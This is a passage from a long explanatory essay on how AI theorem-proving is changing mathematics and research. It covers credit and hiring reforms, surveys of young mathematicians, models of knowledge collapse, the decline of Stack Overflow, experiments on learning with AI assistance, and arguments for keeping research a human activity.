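The two sides disagree most about whether refusing is possible. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), write in *Mathematics of the Future* that "there is no button to opt out". They are right that a boycott by mathematicians would not stop companies from proving theorems. But mathematicians decide whom they hire and admire, and most of Weinreich's proposals concern those decisions. For example, departments could reserve some posts for people who avoid AI or give more weight to papers written without it. Such rules would be hard to enforce. Fortnow expects that once committees judge people by their statements about AI use, people will word those statements carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

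Weinreich's essay drew about 150 emails within six weeks and led to the Association for Human Mathematics. More than 100 mathematicians launched the association on September 9, and it had about 700 members later that month. A group of Fields medallists wrote a milder statement, objecting to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark and describing a "severe misalignment" between the companies and mathematicians. It gathered 8,000 endorsements in about the same time. Signing a statement requires no sacrifice, so the larger number is weaker evidence of how many people would give up using AI themselves.

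The Leiden Declaration, a public statement from June, takes a middle position, recommending standards for proofs, authorship and human oversight while leaving signatories considerable freedom. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by accepting responsibility for the correctness of its results but rejecting the call to "affirm the humanity of authorship", because naming a human author for a proof that a machine produced alone would misrepresent both. OpenAI has a point, since naming a false author would corrupt the record of who found what. But if a theorem has no human author, nobody has to answer questions about it.

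Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his fear of "the possible destruction of mathematical culture", with results piling up that no community of human experts understands. He saw no practical way to slow the change, and proposed giving credit to the people who explain machine results and connect them with the rest of mathematics.

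### New ways of giving credit

Theoretical computer scientists have gone furthest in changing their rules. Their field borders on mathematics, and its researchers make their names largely through conferences. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, write that people can now use AI to produce papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or knowing why anyone studied them. Such authors could not answer questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

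For STOC's 2027 meeting, nobody may submit more than five papers. All listed authors must be human, and their names and papers are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

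Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five. The 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, and possibly many more without new rules. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 before, although outside reviewers do some of this work. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, reported increases of 50% and 66%. These counts do not show how many of the papers AI wrote or how good they are, but reviewers need time for all of them.

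Employers have a similar problem. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, estimates that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If so, hiring committees can no longer tell candidates apart by what they have written. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider any number of a candidate's earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onwards. Committees would also test how well candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

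Some institutions already limit the number of papers they consider. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants on a few selected publications, and that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three. She admits that the practice is far from universal, since only one or two of the jobs she applied for used it. Testing for understanding is the bigger change, because a committee cannot do it by reading papers.

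The speakers in the dialogue *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) go further, arguing that mathematicians will have to contribute to human understanding and communicate it well, because a hiring committee would have no reason to choose anyone who did not. The argument shows what a committee should look for if it has a post to fill, but not that universities will keep funding the posts. The speakers themselves add "if hiring does actually continue".

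Etingof and Gerovitch want to replace what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers on priority and lists of publications. They would judge people by their "intellectual agency", which includes deep understanding, judgment, vision and the ability to communicate. Departments would look for these qualities in talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and would no longer rely on papers alone. Students and professors could also work together in laboratories that use AI and check its output carefully.

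Weinreich, who opposes AI, proposes something similar. Anyone who showed the understanding expected of an author could claim co-ownership of a result, even years after its publication, so some papers might end up with hundreds of owners. Opponents and users of AI thus both want to weaken the priority rule and reward people for what they understand.

This would probably suit the new conditions better, but it would lose a valuable feature of the old system, which let an unknown student send a proof to strangers on another continent, who could check it without having to trust the student. An assessment based on long conversations requires someone to invite the student first. It also takes far more time, since Weinreich reckons that explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course. And it leaves more room for favouritism, which Bessis thought rewarding theorems had limited.

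Outsiders would bear part of the loss, just when AI has made it easier for them to contribute. Thompson mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, who used ChatGPT to prove Crouzeix's conjecture after professionals had failed for decades. In a community that rewards only understanding, Jin would have to learn enough of the subject to explain the proof, or receive little credit for it.

### Have mathematicians lost jobs and students?

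So far the evidence of distress is much stronger than the evidence of lost posts. The best source on young researchers is a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT, of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 69.9% said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

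The figure counts a slight doubt the same as a firm decision to leave. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and its organisers warn that it is not a rigorous study. But almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, and mathematicians may have become more worried since. Several respondents said they had not changed their plans. One planned to stay in mathematics for now but be ready to change careers later.

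Doctoral programmes have shrunk for several reasons. In November Dartmouth College announced that it would admit no new doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28, citing a review of the department. The programme usually takes seven to nine a year. D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, notes that Dartmouth was also trying to cut its spending by 50 million dollars. The Chinese outlet Cover News (2026), in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*, relays an interview with an unnamed professor in the department, who put falling federal support for theory and the administration's new priorities first. The professor added that AI had made it harder to justify training built only around finding proofs. George Washington University had paused its mathematics programme for a year because of financial pressure, and has announced that funded places will return in autumn 2027.

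Admissions figures for all subjects combined are no better as evidence about AI. Cover News cites a survey of 55 American research universities in which doctoral admissions for autumn 2026 fell by 15%. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) cites data showing that applications from American students rose by 3% while those from abroad fell by 21%. If AI had put students off research, applications from Americans should have fallen too. Most applicants for autumn 2026 would also have decided before the unit distance result in May. Applications for 2027, many of them due this month, will be the first from students who have seen machines solve famous problems.

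The evidence on academic jobs is anecdotal. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that quite a few computer science departments are advertising several positions, mostly at universities with sound finances, while many others have cut or frozen hiring. It predicts that the strongest theorists will still find good posts but those just below them will struggle more than before. Its explanations include visa policy, research funding and falling student numbers as well as AI.

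Some protections may delay any effect on jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that endowments reserved for mathematics pay for a noticeable share of posts, and that teaching will sustain others. One respondent to the survey worried that an administrator would compare $2,000 worth of AI use with a $40,000 grant for a postdoc. Universities could choose AI gradually, by not replacing people who leave, and the change would take years to show up in the number of mathematicians.

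### Is the community splitting?

Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, calls this perhaps the deepest crisis in the history of mathematics and describes departments in turmoil, divided like the Ancients and Moderns who quarrelled over whether modern writers could equal the classical ones. The division is not simply between people who use AI and people who don't. Tsimerman fears what AI may do to the world and went to work at OpenAI, while Gowers shares many of the critics' fears and would not sign their declaration.

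Money may divide mathematicians as much as principle does. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves. One respondent feared that the job market would become "a big class struggle" between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who could not.

There are also small signs of damaged trust. One respondent's laboratory showed a visiting graduate student unfinished work on a problem its members had agreed to solve mostly without AI. The visitor then privately sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. The respondent found this unnerving, though nobody had stolen anything. Showing a colleague an open problem used to be fairly safe, because the colleague would need months to solve it. Another respondent found it difficult even to go to seminars when individual work seemed unlikely to matter.

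Yet mathematicians have organised themselves remarkably quickly. Besides the association and the declarations, nine leading mathematicians formed an advisory group in September to guide AI companies. In these months mathematicians had more to do with one another than usual, whereas pessimists predict that people who stop needing each other will drift apart. A common threat may explain this, much as a stuck truck brought together the hostile boys in Sherif's experiment. Mathematicians also have a task that machines cannot finish for them, since a new system of credit works only if mathematicians themselves respect the people it rewards.

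That task could lead to conflict if there are fewer academic jobs. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some for mathematicians who avoid AI. The blog Computational Complexity advises this year's job candidates in theoretical computer science to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements.

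## Do plentiful machine answers stop people from learning and sharing knowledge?

Mathematicians can agree to reward one another for understanding a proof, but most other people learn because they need an answer. A programmer studies an error because the program has to run, and may then post the solution online, where it helps thousands of others. Economists call this benefit to others an externality. The programmer does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so even without AI, people learn and share less than would be best for everyone. If a machine supplies a working fix in seconds, the programmer has little reason to study the error, and everyone else loses the explanation the programmer might have posted.

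### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, people's decisions depend on knowledge that applies everywhere and knowledge of the particular case, and the second is useless without the first. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works as well as what is wrong with a particular patient.

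In the model, each person chooses only how much effort to put into learning. That effort improves their judgment of the case at hand and adds a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits. People ignore this second effect when they choose, because each person's contribution is tiny. AI gives free advice on the case at hand but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge. People therefore learn less as the advice becomes more accurate. They learn more when there is more general knowledge, because it lets them do more with what they find out about their own case.

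The model measures shared knowledge, *K*, by how precise society's best estimate of the general facts is: 1/*K* is the expected squared error. One generation's learning adds *L* to *K*. Then the world changes, as new diseases and new software appear, and this adds *d* to the squared error. The next generation inherits *K*′, where

1/*K*′ = 1/(*K* + *L*) + *d*.

Whether *K* can fall all the way to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, *ε* (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the private return to learning falls by 1%. When *K* is close to zero, keeping it from falling takes learning proportional to *K*². The usefulness of shared knowledge is then proportional to the square root of *K*, so people choose effort proportional to *K*^(*ε*/2). If *ε* is above 4, effort shrinks faster than *K*² and the remaining knowledge is lost. Even then, knowledge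 collapses from any starting point only if the AI is accurate enough. If the AI is less accurate, the outcome depends on how much people knew to begin with.

Suppose that *d* = 0.1 and that *K* and *L* are both 5. Then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next generation also inherits 5 and knowledge holds steady. Now AI arrives and leaves only a fraction *r* of the private return to learning. A simplified rule for learning, which ignores the diminishing returns to a person's own effort, is

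*L* = 5 × (*r* × *u*)^*ε*.

Here *u* is the usefulness of shared knowledge compared with the start. As in the model, it depends on the chance that the shared estimate is within 1 of the truth, with errors that follow a bell curve. If *r* = 0.5 and *ε* = 5, *L* drops at once from 5 to 5/32, or about 0.16, and the next generation inherits 3.4. Since *u* is now lower, that generation learns even less. Repeating the calculation gives these long-run levels:

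| Private return that remains with AI (*r*) | Long-run *K* if *ε* = 2 | Long-run *K* if *ε* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0 |

Even in the worst case, *K* declines gradually and is still about 1 after ten generations. People could use ever better advice for a long time before they noticed the decline.

Nobody knows the real elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the model depends on it and that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it. A value of 4 is high, since it means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the return to learning fell by a tenth. An amateur programmer could stop studying at any time, but doctors could hardly cut back because they cannot qualify without years of training. Acemoglu and colleagues give this as a reason why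 effort may be less elastic in medicine.

In the model, improving AI's accuracy beyond a certain point also leaves people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider letting a regulator deliberately make AI advice less accurate. A government would probably struggle to justify giving patients less accurate diagnoses so that future doctors study harder. Their other remedy, improving how people pool what they learn, always helps in the model and does not require making the advice worse.

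Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, reached a similar conclusion earlier with a different model. He assumed that AI answers cluster around the most common views, while rarer ideas take more effort to find. In his simulation, people chose between the full range of ideas and a cheaper, narrower selection from AI. They kept learning, but they all learned much the same things. When the AI option was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

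### Fewer questions between strangers

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as poor ones.

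People have since almost stopped asking questions on the site. It received 1,442 in July, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI is not the only cause, since the number of questions a year had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators. But the number then fell by 92% in three years, from about 1.34 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, and an old reputation for hostility cannot easily explain such a sudden change.

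Basic questions fell fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic and 15% advanced, but three years later under 7% were basic and 54% advanced. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes simple knowledge while harder knowledge persists, but the later percentages are shares of a much smaller total. If the sample's percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

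People with hard questions also need experts, who may leave for reasons other than machine answers. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a similar site for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13. But the share of accepted answers that came from users with the highest reputation scores had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

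On Reddit, people kept asking each other for advice after ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give advice on matters such as law, money and medicine with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. Some of the declines that researchers have blamed on AI may therefore be ordinary drift.

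This is a reason not to rely on any single estimate, but it casts little doubt on the later collapse of Stack Overflow. The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI and its answers were much worse. Programmers can also test an answer by running the code, whereas someone with a legal problem may want to hear from a person who has been through it.

Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may also still be explaining things to each other in private chats and company documents, where researchers cannot count the explanations. If so, the figures overstate how much knowledge has disappeared. The change would still be a loss for social cohesion, because people in a company chat mostly know each other already, while a public site put strangers in touch.

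### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

Several experiments have tested whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in all. In one, the researchers randomly assigned adults to solve 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Among the 585 people in the final analysis, those who had been given the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

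An earlier experiment in the series found a bigger gap, 57% for the group with AI against 74% for the group without it, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. What people asked for also seemed to matter. Those who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who wanted hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but they chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain the result. The session took about fifteen minutes, and nobody earned more for correct answers. The experiment shows that people practised less and perhaps resented losing the tool, but it does not show a lasting loss of skill.

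*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a similar result among professionals. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave AI to some of 52 software developers during a learning task. Those with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it.

Evidence from ordinary work is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who check the bowel for growths that can become cancer. When working without AI, they found such a growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the average number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

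People may not notice what they have failed to learn. In the 2026 logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people scored systematically higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. An employer or teacher who sees only the assisted work would overestimate what those people can do alone.

AI can also teach, but how well it does so depends heavily on its design. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse on their own than students who had practised without it. A version that guided students through the steps largely avoided this harm. However, even a good AI tutor can only help students who have a reason to learn.

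### Are students giving up computer science?

Computer science is an obvious place to check whether people stop learning a skill when machines make it less valuable. After years of growth, enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges. Graduate programmes lost a larger share of their students than undergraduate ones.

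Press reports attribute the fall in computer science enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. This is plausible, but high interest rates or earlier overhiring can also cause a shortage of jobs. American students also left computer science for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when no AI could do the work. Some students may now be choosing new degrees in AI or data science, which the statistics count separately. Enrolment has fallen more in graduate programmes, probably in large part because of visa policy, since many of their students come from abroad.

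Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in the same autumn. Young people were choosing other subjects, with no sign in these figures that they were giving up on learning. This fits the part of the model in which students respond when the private return to a subject falls. It also shows that the argument is limited while people still need jobs, because a student who leaves computer science has to learn something else to earn a living. Students in a society without work would not have that reason to learn.

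### Why some people would go on learning

The basic model leaves out anyone who learns or teaches for reasons that AI does not affect. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the model's result depends on this omission. She draws on evolutionary anthropology research on women past childbearing age, who help children survive and pass on what they know. Teachers, senior doctors and enthusiasts can have a similar role. A machine that solves their problems does not remove their motive for sharing knowledge, because they don't share it to solve those problems.

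In the numerical example, suppose that a few such people add 0.5 to shared knowledge in every generation, a tenth of what the whole population added before AI. Then *K* can never fall below 2, or 40% of its original level, even if everyone else stops learning, since 1/2.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. But there may be no one to replace the teachers. Today's senior doctors became experts partly by working through the cases that a machine would now handle, and a grandmother can teach only children who are willing to listen.

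Learning could also become more rewarding when few people do it. In a related result that anthropologists call Rogers' paradox, easy copying may not make a population better off in the long run, because copying benefits people only while enough others learn for themselves. When too many people copy, their information goes out of date and learning becomes worthwhile again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy an AI that tracked what the population believed. Access to the AI did not remove the paradox. The population did better when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

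In Rogers' account, ignorance creates an opportunity for anyone who studies. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it makes studying less useful, because nobody has the background to apply what they find. Each account could be true of different subjects. A gardener can learn from experience that the AI's planting dates are wrong, but a patient who distrusts a diagnosis needs to know a lot about medicine to improve on it.

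The most serious objection to the model is that machines now produce general knowledge too. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension, and name formal proof checking as a field where it can happen. They add machine research to *L* in the equation. If machines in the example added 5 in every generation, *K* would stay at 5 instead of collapsing to zero, even if no human learned anything. This year's results in mathematics suggest that in some fields machines can already do far more than keep the stock of knowledge steady. Collapse is a more realistic danger in subjects where checking an answer takes years of trials or depends on people's opinions, because an AI trained on its own mistakes has nothing to correct them.

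In *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery*, Callaghan (2025) expects that once ideas are abundant, directing them towards what people need will be scarce and valuable. He thinks care, mentoring and coordination will matter more, and wants universities to concentrate on them. His paper is openly speculative, and he gives little reason to think that a machine that can do research could not also work out what people need.

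### What people know and what is merely available

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge that everyone can use at once without studying it. In practice, a result can exist in a library or a machine without any living person understanding it. The amount of knowledge that exists can therefore grow while the amount people understand shrinks, and machine research makes this much more likely. The knowledge that exists may be enough for health and prosperity, since a drug can cure a patient even if nobody understands how it works.

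Social cohesion depends more on what living people know. Neighbours have a reason to talk to the one person in the street who understands boilers, until they can get the same advice from a phone. People also need some knowledge to take part in public decisions. A resident who understands flooding can question the council's plan for a river, and others may trust the plan more because someone they know has checked it. If a machine produces the plan and neither councillors nor residents can follow its reasoning, residents have to accept or reject the whole plan without being able to check it.

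Not everyone would have to be an expert for this to work. Most people today could not explain how a vaccine is tested, and they rely on doctors who can. Most people could therefore stop learning most subjects, and each town could still have enough experts to ask. A society would be in more trouble if its experts all lived in a few places or came from one class, because everyone else would then have to trust strangers they rarely meet.

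If Peterson is right that AI steers everyone towards the same views, it could bring people closer in one respect, because they would have more beliefs in common, which Durkheim considered the older source of solidarity. But they would also have fewer surprising things to tell each other.

Stack Overflow shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Its archive of about 24 million questions is still readable, so little of what its users wrote has been lost, but the exchange between them has nearly stopped. It is uncertain how much goodwill was lost with it, because the site was often unfriendly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Programmers who now get patient answers from a machine may not miss asking strangers.

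Exchanges in which people want more than information may outlast those in which they want only information. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment in which people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew that an AI had written it. Someone who asks a forum how to cope with a parent's death wants a person who understands, and many who answer learned what they know by losing a parent themselves.

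## Could research remain a human activity once machines do it better?

A theorem is equally true whoever proves it, so anyone who expects human research to continue has to explain why people would keep doing it when machines get better results. Some writers answer that the aim was always human understanding, and others that only people can decide which questions matter. Others think that a public needs trained minds to govern its machines, or that research can continue as a sport or craft. Essays often combine several of these arguments, but each has its own weakness. Only the comparison with sport can be checked against years of evidence, because machines overtook people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016.

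### Was the aim always understanding?

The American geometer William Thurston gave this view its best-known form in 1994. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why four colours are enough for any map, and they couldn't learn that from the calculation.

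For Thurston, understanding exists in people's heads and takes many forms. For example, the derivative of a function can be understood as the slope of its graph, the speed of a moving object at one instant, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Specialists in the same subject can often explain the idea of a new proof to each other in minutes by talking, drawing and waving their hands. A lecture on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper is 15 or 20 pages long and takes hours or days to read.

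On this view, a machine that proves a theorem leaves much of the work undone. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of research and understanding its product. Some opponents of AI agree. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, rejects the technology on environmental and ethical grounds but shares Thurston's account of what mathematicians are for.

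In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto makes the same point with a thought experiment. He imagines a library in which superintelligent machines have already written down every possible proof. Mathematicians could not prove anything new there, but he thinks they would be very excited and get straight to work. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he said, because the job is to understand things.

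The word "always" is too strong, however. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget the context of Thurston's essay. He was defending himself after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised mathematics that runs ahead of proof and used his work as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that he had described the understanding "a teacher might want to instill in students".

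Mathematicians have wanted answers, prizes and posts as well as understanding, and they seldom had to choose between them. According to the Fields medallist Terence Tao in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), solving a hard problem usually also produced a new technique, a group of people who used it, and eventually students and textbooks. Success at one aim was therefore a fair sign of success at the others. Machine proofs break this link, just as Bessis argued that they break the link between theorems and concepts.

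If the aim of research is understanding, machines might one day serve it better than people do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wants to keep human understanding at the centre of research, but allows that some people may be happy to leave understanding to machines too. So far machines have explained their work badly. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, says in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) that the top models overexplain the easy parts and hurry through the hard ones.

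One reason may be that models learn from finished texts. Mathematicians constantly use intuitions that they leave out of the curriculum, which Bessis calls "secret math." Tao adds that a machine's prose could be too smooth to learn from. Human authors who struggled with a step often leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. But he expects machines to get much better at exposition.

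In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) briefly answers this worry by saying that a machine cannot be better than people at people talking to one another. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that people would choose to talk, and Aougab's own example suggests they would not. MathOverflow, the research mathematicians' counterpart to Stack Overflow, shares its reputation for hostility to newcomers, and he wonders who would put up with that when they could ask ChatGPT.

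If machines became the best teachers, people could understand more mathematics than ever but have less reason to talk to each other. Thurston would probably not have called that success. He wrote in a 2010 MathOverflow answer, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians".

Learning a known result also differs from finding a new one. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student for whom learning mathematics is emotionally tied to discovery. Hampshire asks whether authors would keep writing if a library already held every possible book. Collas answers that "discovery" has two meanings. One is being the first in the world to find something, which machines will make rarer. The other is going from confusion to understanding, which every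 learner has to do even when others already understand.

The distinction helps, but working toward an answer is different when the answer is a click away. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who went to OpenAI, has written that he does mathematics largely because he enjoys it, including the challenge of solving problems, and that many others might not want to continue if problem solving disappeared. Mathematicians could refuse to look at the answer, as people do with crosswords, but few people would spend five years on a puzzle whose solution they could look up.

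Thurston's own career is a warning that rapid progress can drive people out of a field. As a young man he worked on foliations, a branch of geometry, and proved important theorems so quickly that within a couple of years most people were leaving the subject, though many good problems remained. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers had, and the credit system, because people needed to prove theorems of their own as well as understand his. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the notes.

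Most people left foliations even though they still had Thurston's theorems to understand, which counts against the idea that understanding alone keeps people in a subject. It also suggests that how results are released matters. A company that posts hundreds of finished manuscripts in a day is releasing results much more as Thurston did when he was young than as he did later.

### Who decides which questions matter?

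The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman places the human role earlier, in choosing what to study. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians used to rely largely on difficulty to make this choice. A result was important if it solved a famous problem, and they could treat questions of taste as an embarrassment. Difficulty no longer works as a measure of importance when machines can prove theorems on demand. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance has to come from the people who care about them. A machine can help explore the options, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

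Outsiders may call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job, just as a valuer has to mark down gold if someone finds a cheap way to make it. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and DeepMind, draws a related contrast between a "checklist" model of progress, in which mathematicians work through the famous open problems, and an open-ended one that depends on what people want from mathematics. Machines could complete the checklist without finishing mathematics, because people keep revising its purpose.

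Good questions can matter more than answers. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives the example of fifth-degree equations. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from roots can solve them, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve, and that idea changed all of algebra. Klainerman doubts that machines will soon have ideas like this. He calls it irresponsible of Tsimerman to predict that machines will propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

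Klainerman's view gained some support in August, when an OpenAI model found a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. Andreas Thom, whose earlier work the result completed, told The Washington Post that the new concepts emerged only as people engaged with the proof. But that was three months before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and this reliance on people may not last.

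Suppose a machine chose questions better than any mathematician, so that people found its choices more beautiful and more fruitful than their own. A weaker version of Braverman's point would still hold, because people's interest would make a question matter, just as diners decide what tastes good no matter who cooks. But diners need no training as cooks, and people might not need training in mathematics to judge a machine's questions. At a meeting OpenAI held for mathematicians in August, participants discussed a future resembling museum curation, in which AI makes the discoveries and people choose among them.

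Collas thinks that people who only label a machine's output as interesting or dull would gradually lose the taste they need to judge it, because people know where to look from having looked before. Braverman partly agrees, saying that a community can be a credible judge only when plenty of people are doing the work. But then people need some other reason to do it.

### Do people need trained minds to govern machines?

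One such reason is political. Braverman thinks people cannot govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone defers to those machines. He wants numerate people spread through government, industry and daily life as "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail together. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that the more powerful AI grows, the more an educated society will matter for keeping people in control of their future.

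A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it takes a trained person to check that the theorem says what its author meant. Collas describes a project whose members discovered midway that the computer had accepted a statement they did not intend. Lean, a proof assistant, gives functions "junk" values where they should have none, so that dividing by zero, for example, gives zero. A convention like this had changed the statement's meaning while every proof remained valid, so only someone who knew the subject could notice.

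Having many trained people check a machine's plan helps only if they think separately. Suppose each person has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of spotting a particular fault. If a hundred people check independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If all hundred ask the same AI assistant and accept its answer, their chance is no better than the assistant's.

So far this argument supports education much better than research. A citizen needs statistics to question a pension forecast, but can learn it without proving a new theorem. Collas answers that people develop the ability to use knowledge produced elsewhere, which economists call absorptive capacity, only by doing research themselves. That is plausible for the few who would have to follow machine research closely, but much less so for the public. Each person's vigilance also protects everyone else,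 so many people would leave the learning to others unless a government paid for it.

If machines become far better than people at every part of the work, even experts may be able to check only the machines' simplest results. Barak expects AI to find abstractions that make its discoveries easy to follow, much as undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics. But people would then have to trust the machine's own summary of the work they wanted to check.

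This argument assumes that people would still be needed as guardians, if not as discoverers, so it gives no reason for optimism about a society that doesn't need them in either role.

### Research as a sport or craft

Noah Smith accepts that machines will overtake mathematicians, but he thinks mathematicians will lose only what he calls heroism, the knowledge that their own rare ability removes an obstacle for everybody. Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman had it because each solved a problem that had defeated everyone else. Smith says people who love learning mathematics will have more to learn, and those who enjoy the struggle can work without AI, just as sprinters still race although cars are faster. Most people, including truck drivers and financial advisers, never get to be heroes, and they find meaning in families, friends and hobbies. Aougab similarly compares mathematics to dancing,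 which people would not hand over entirely to machines.

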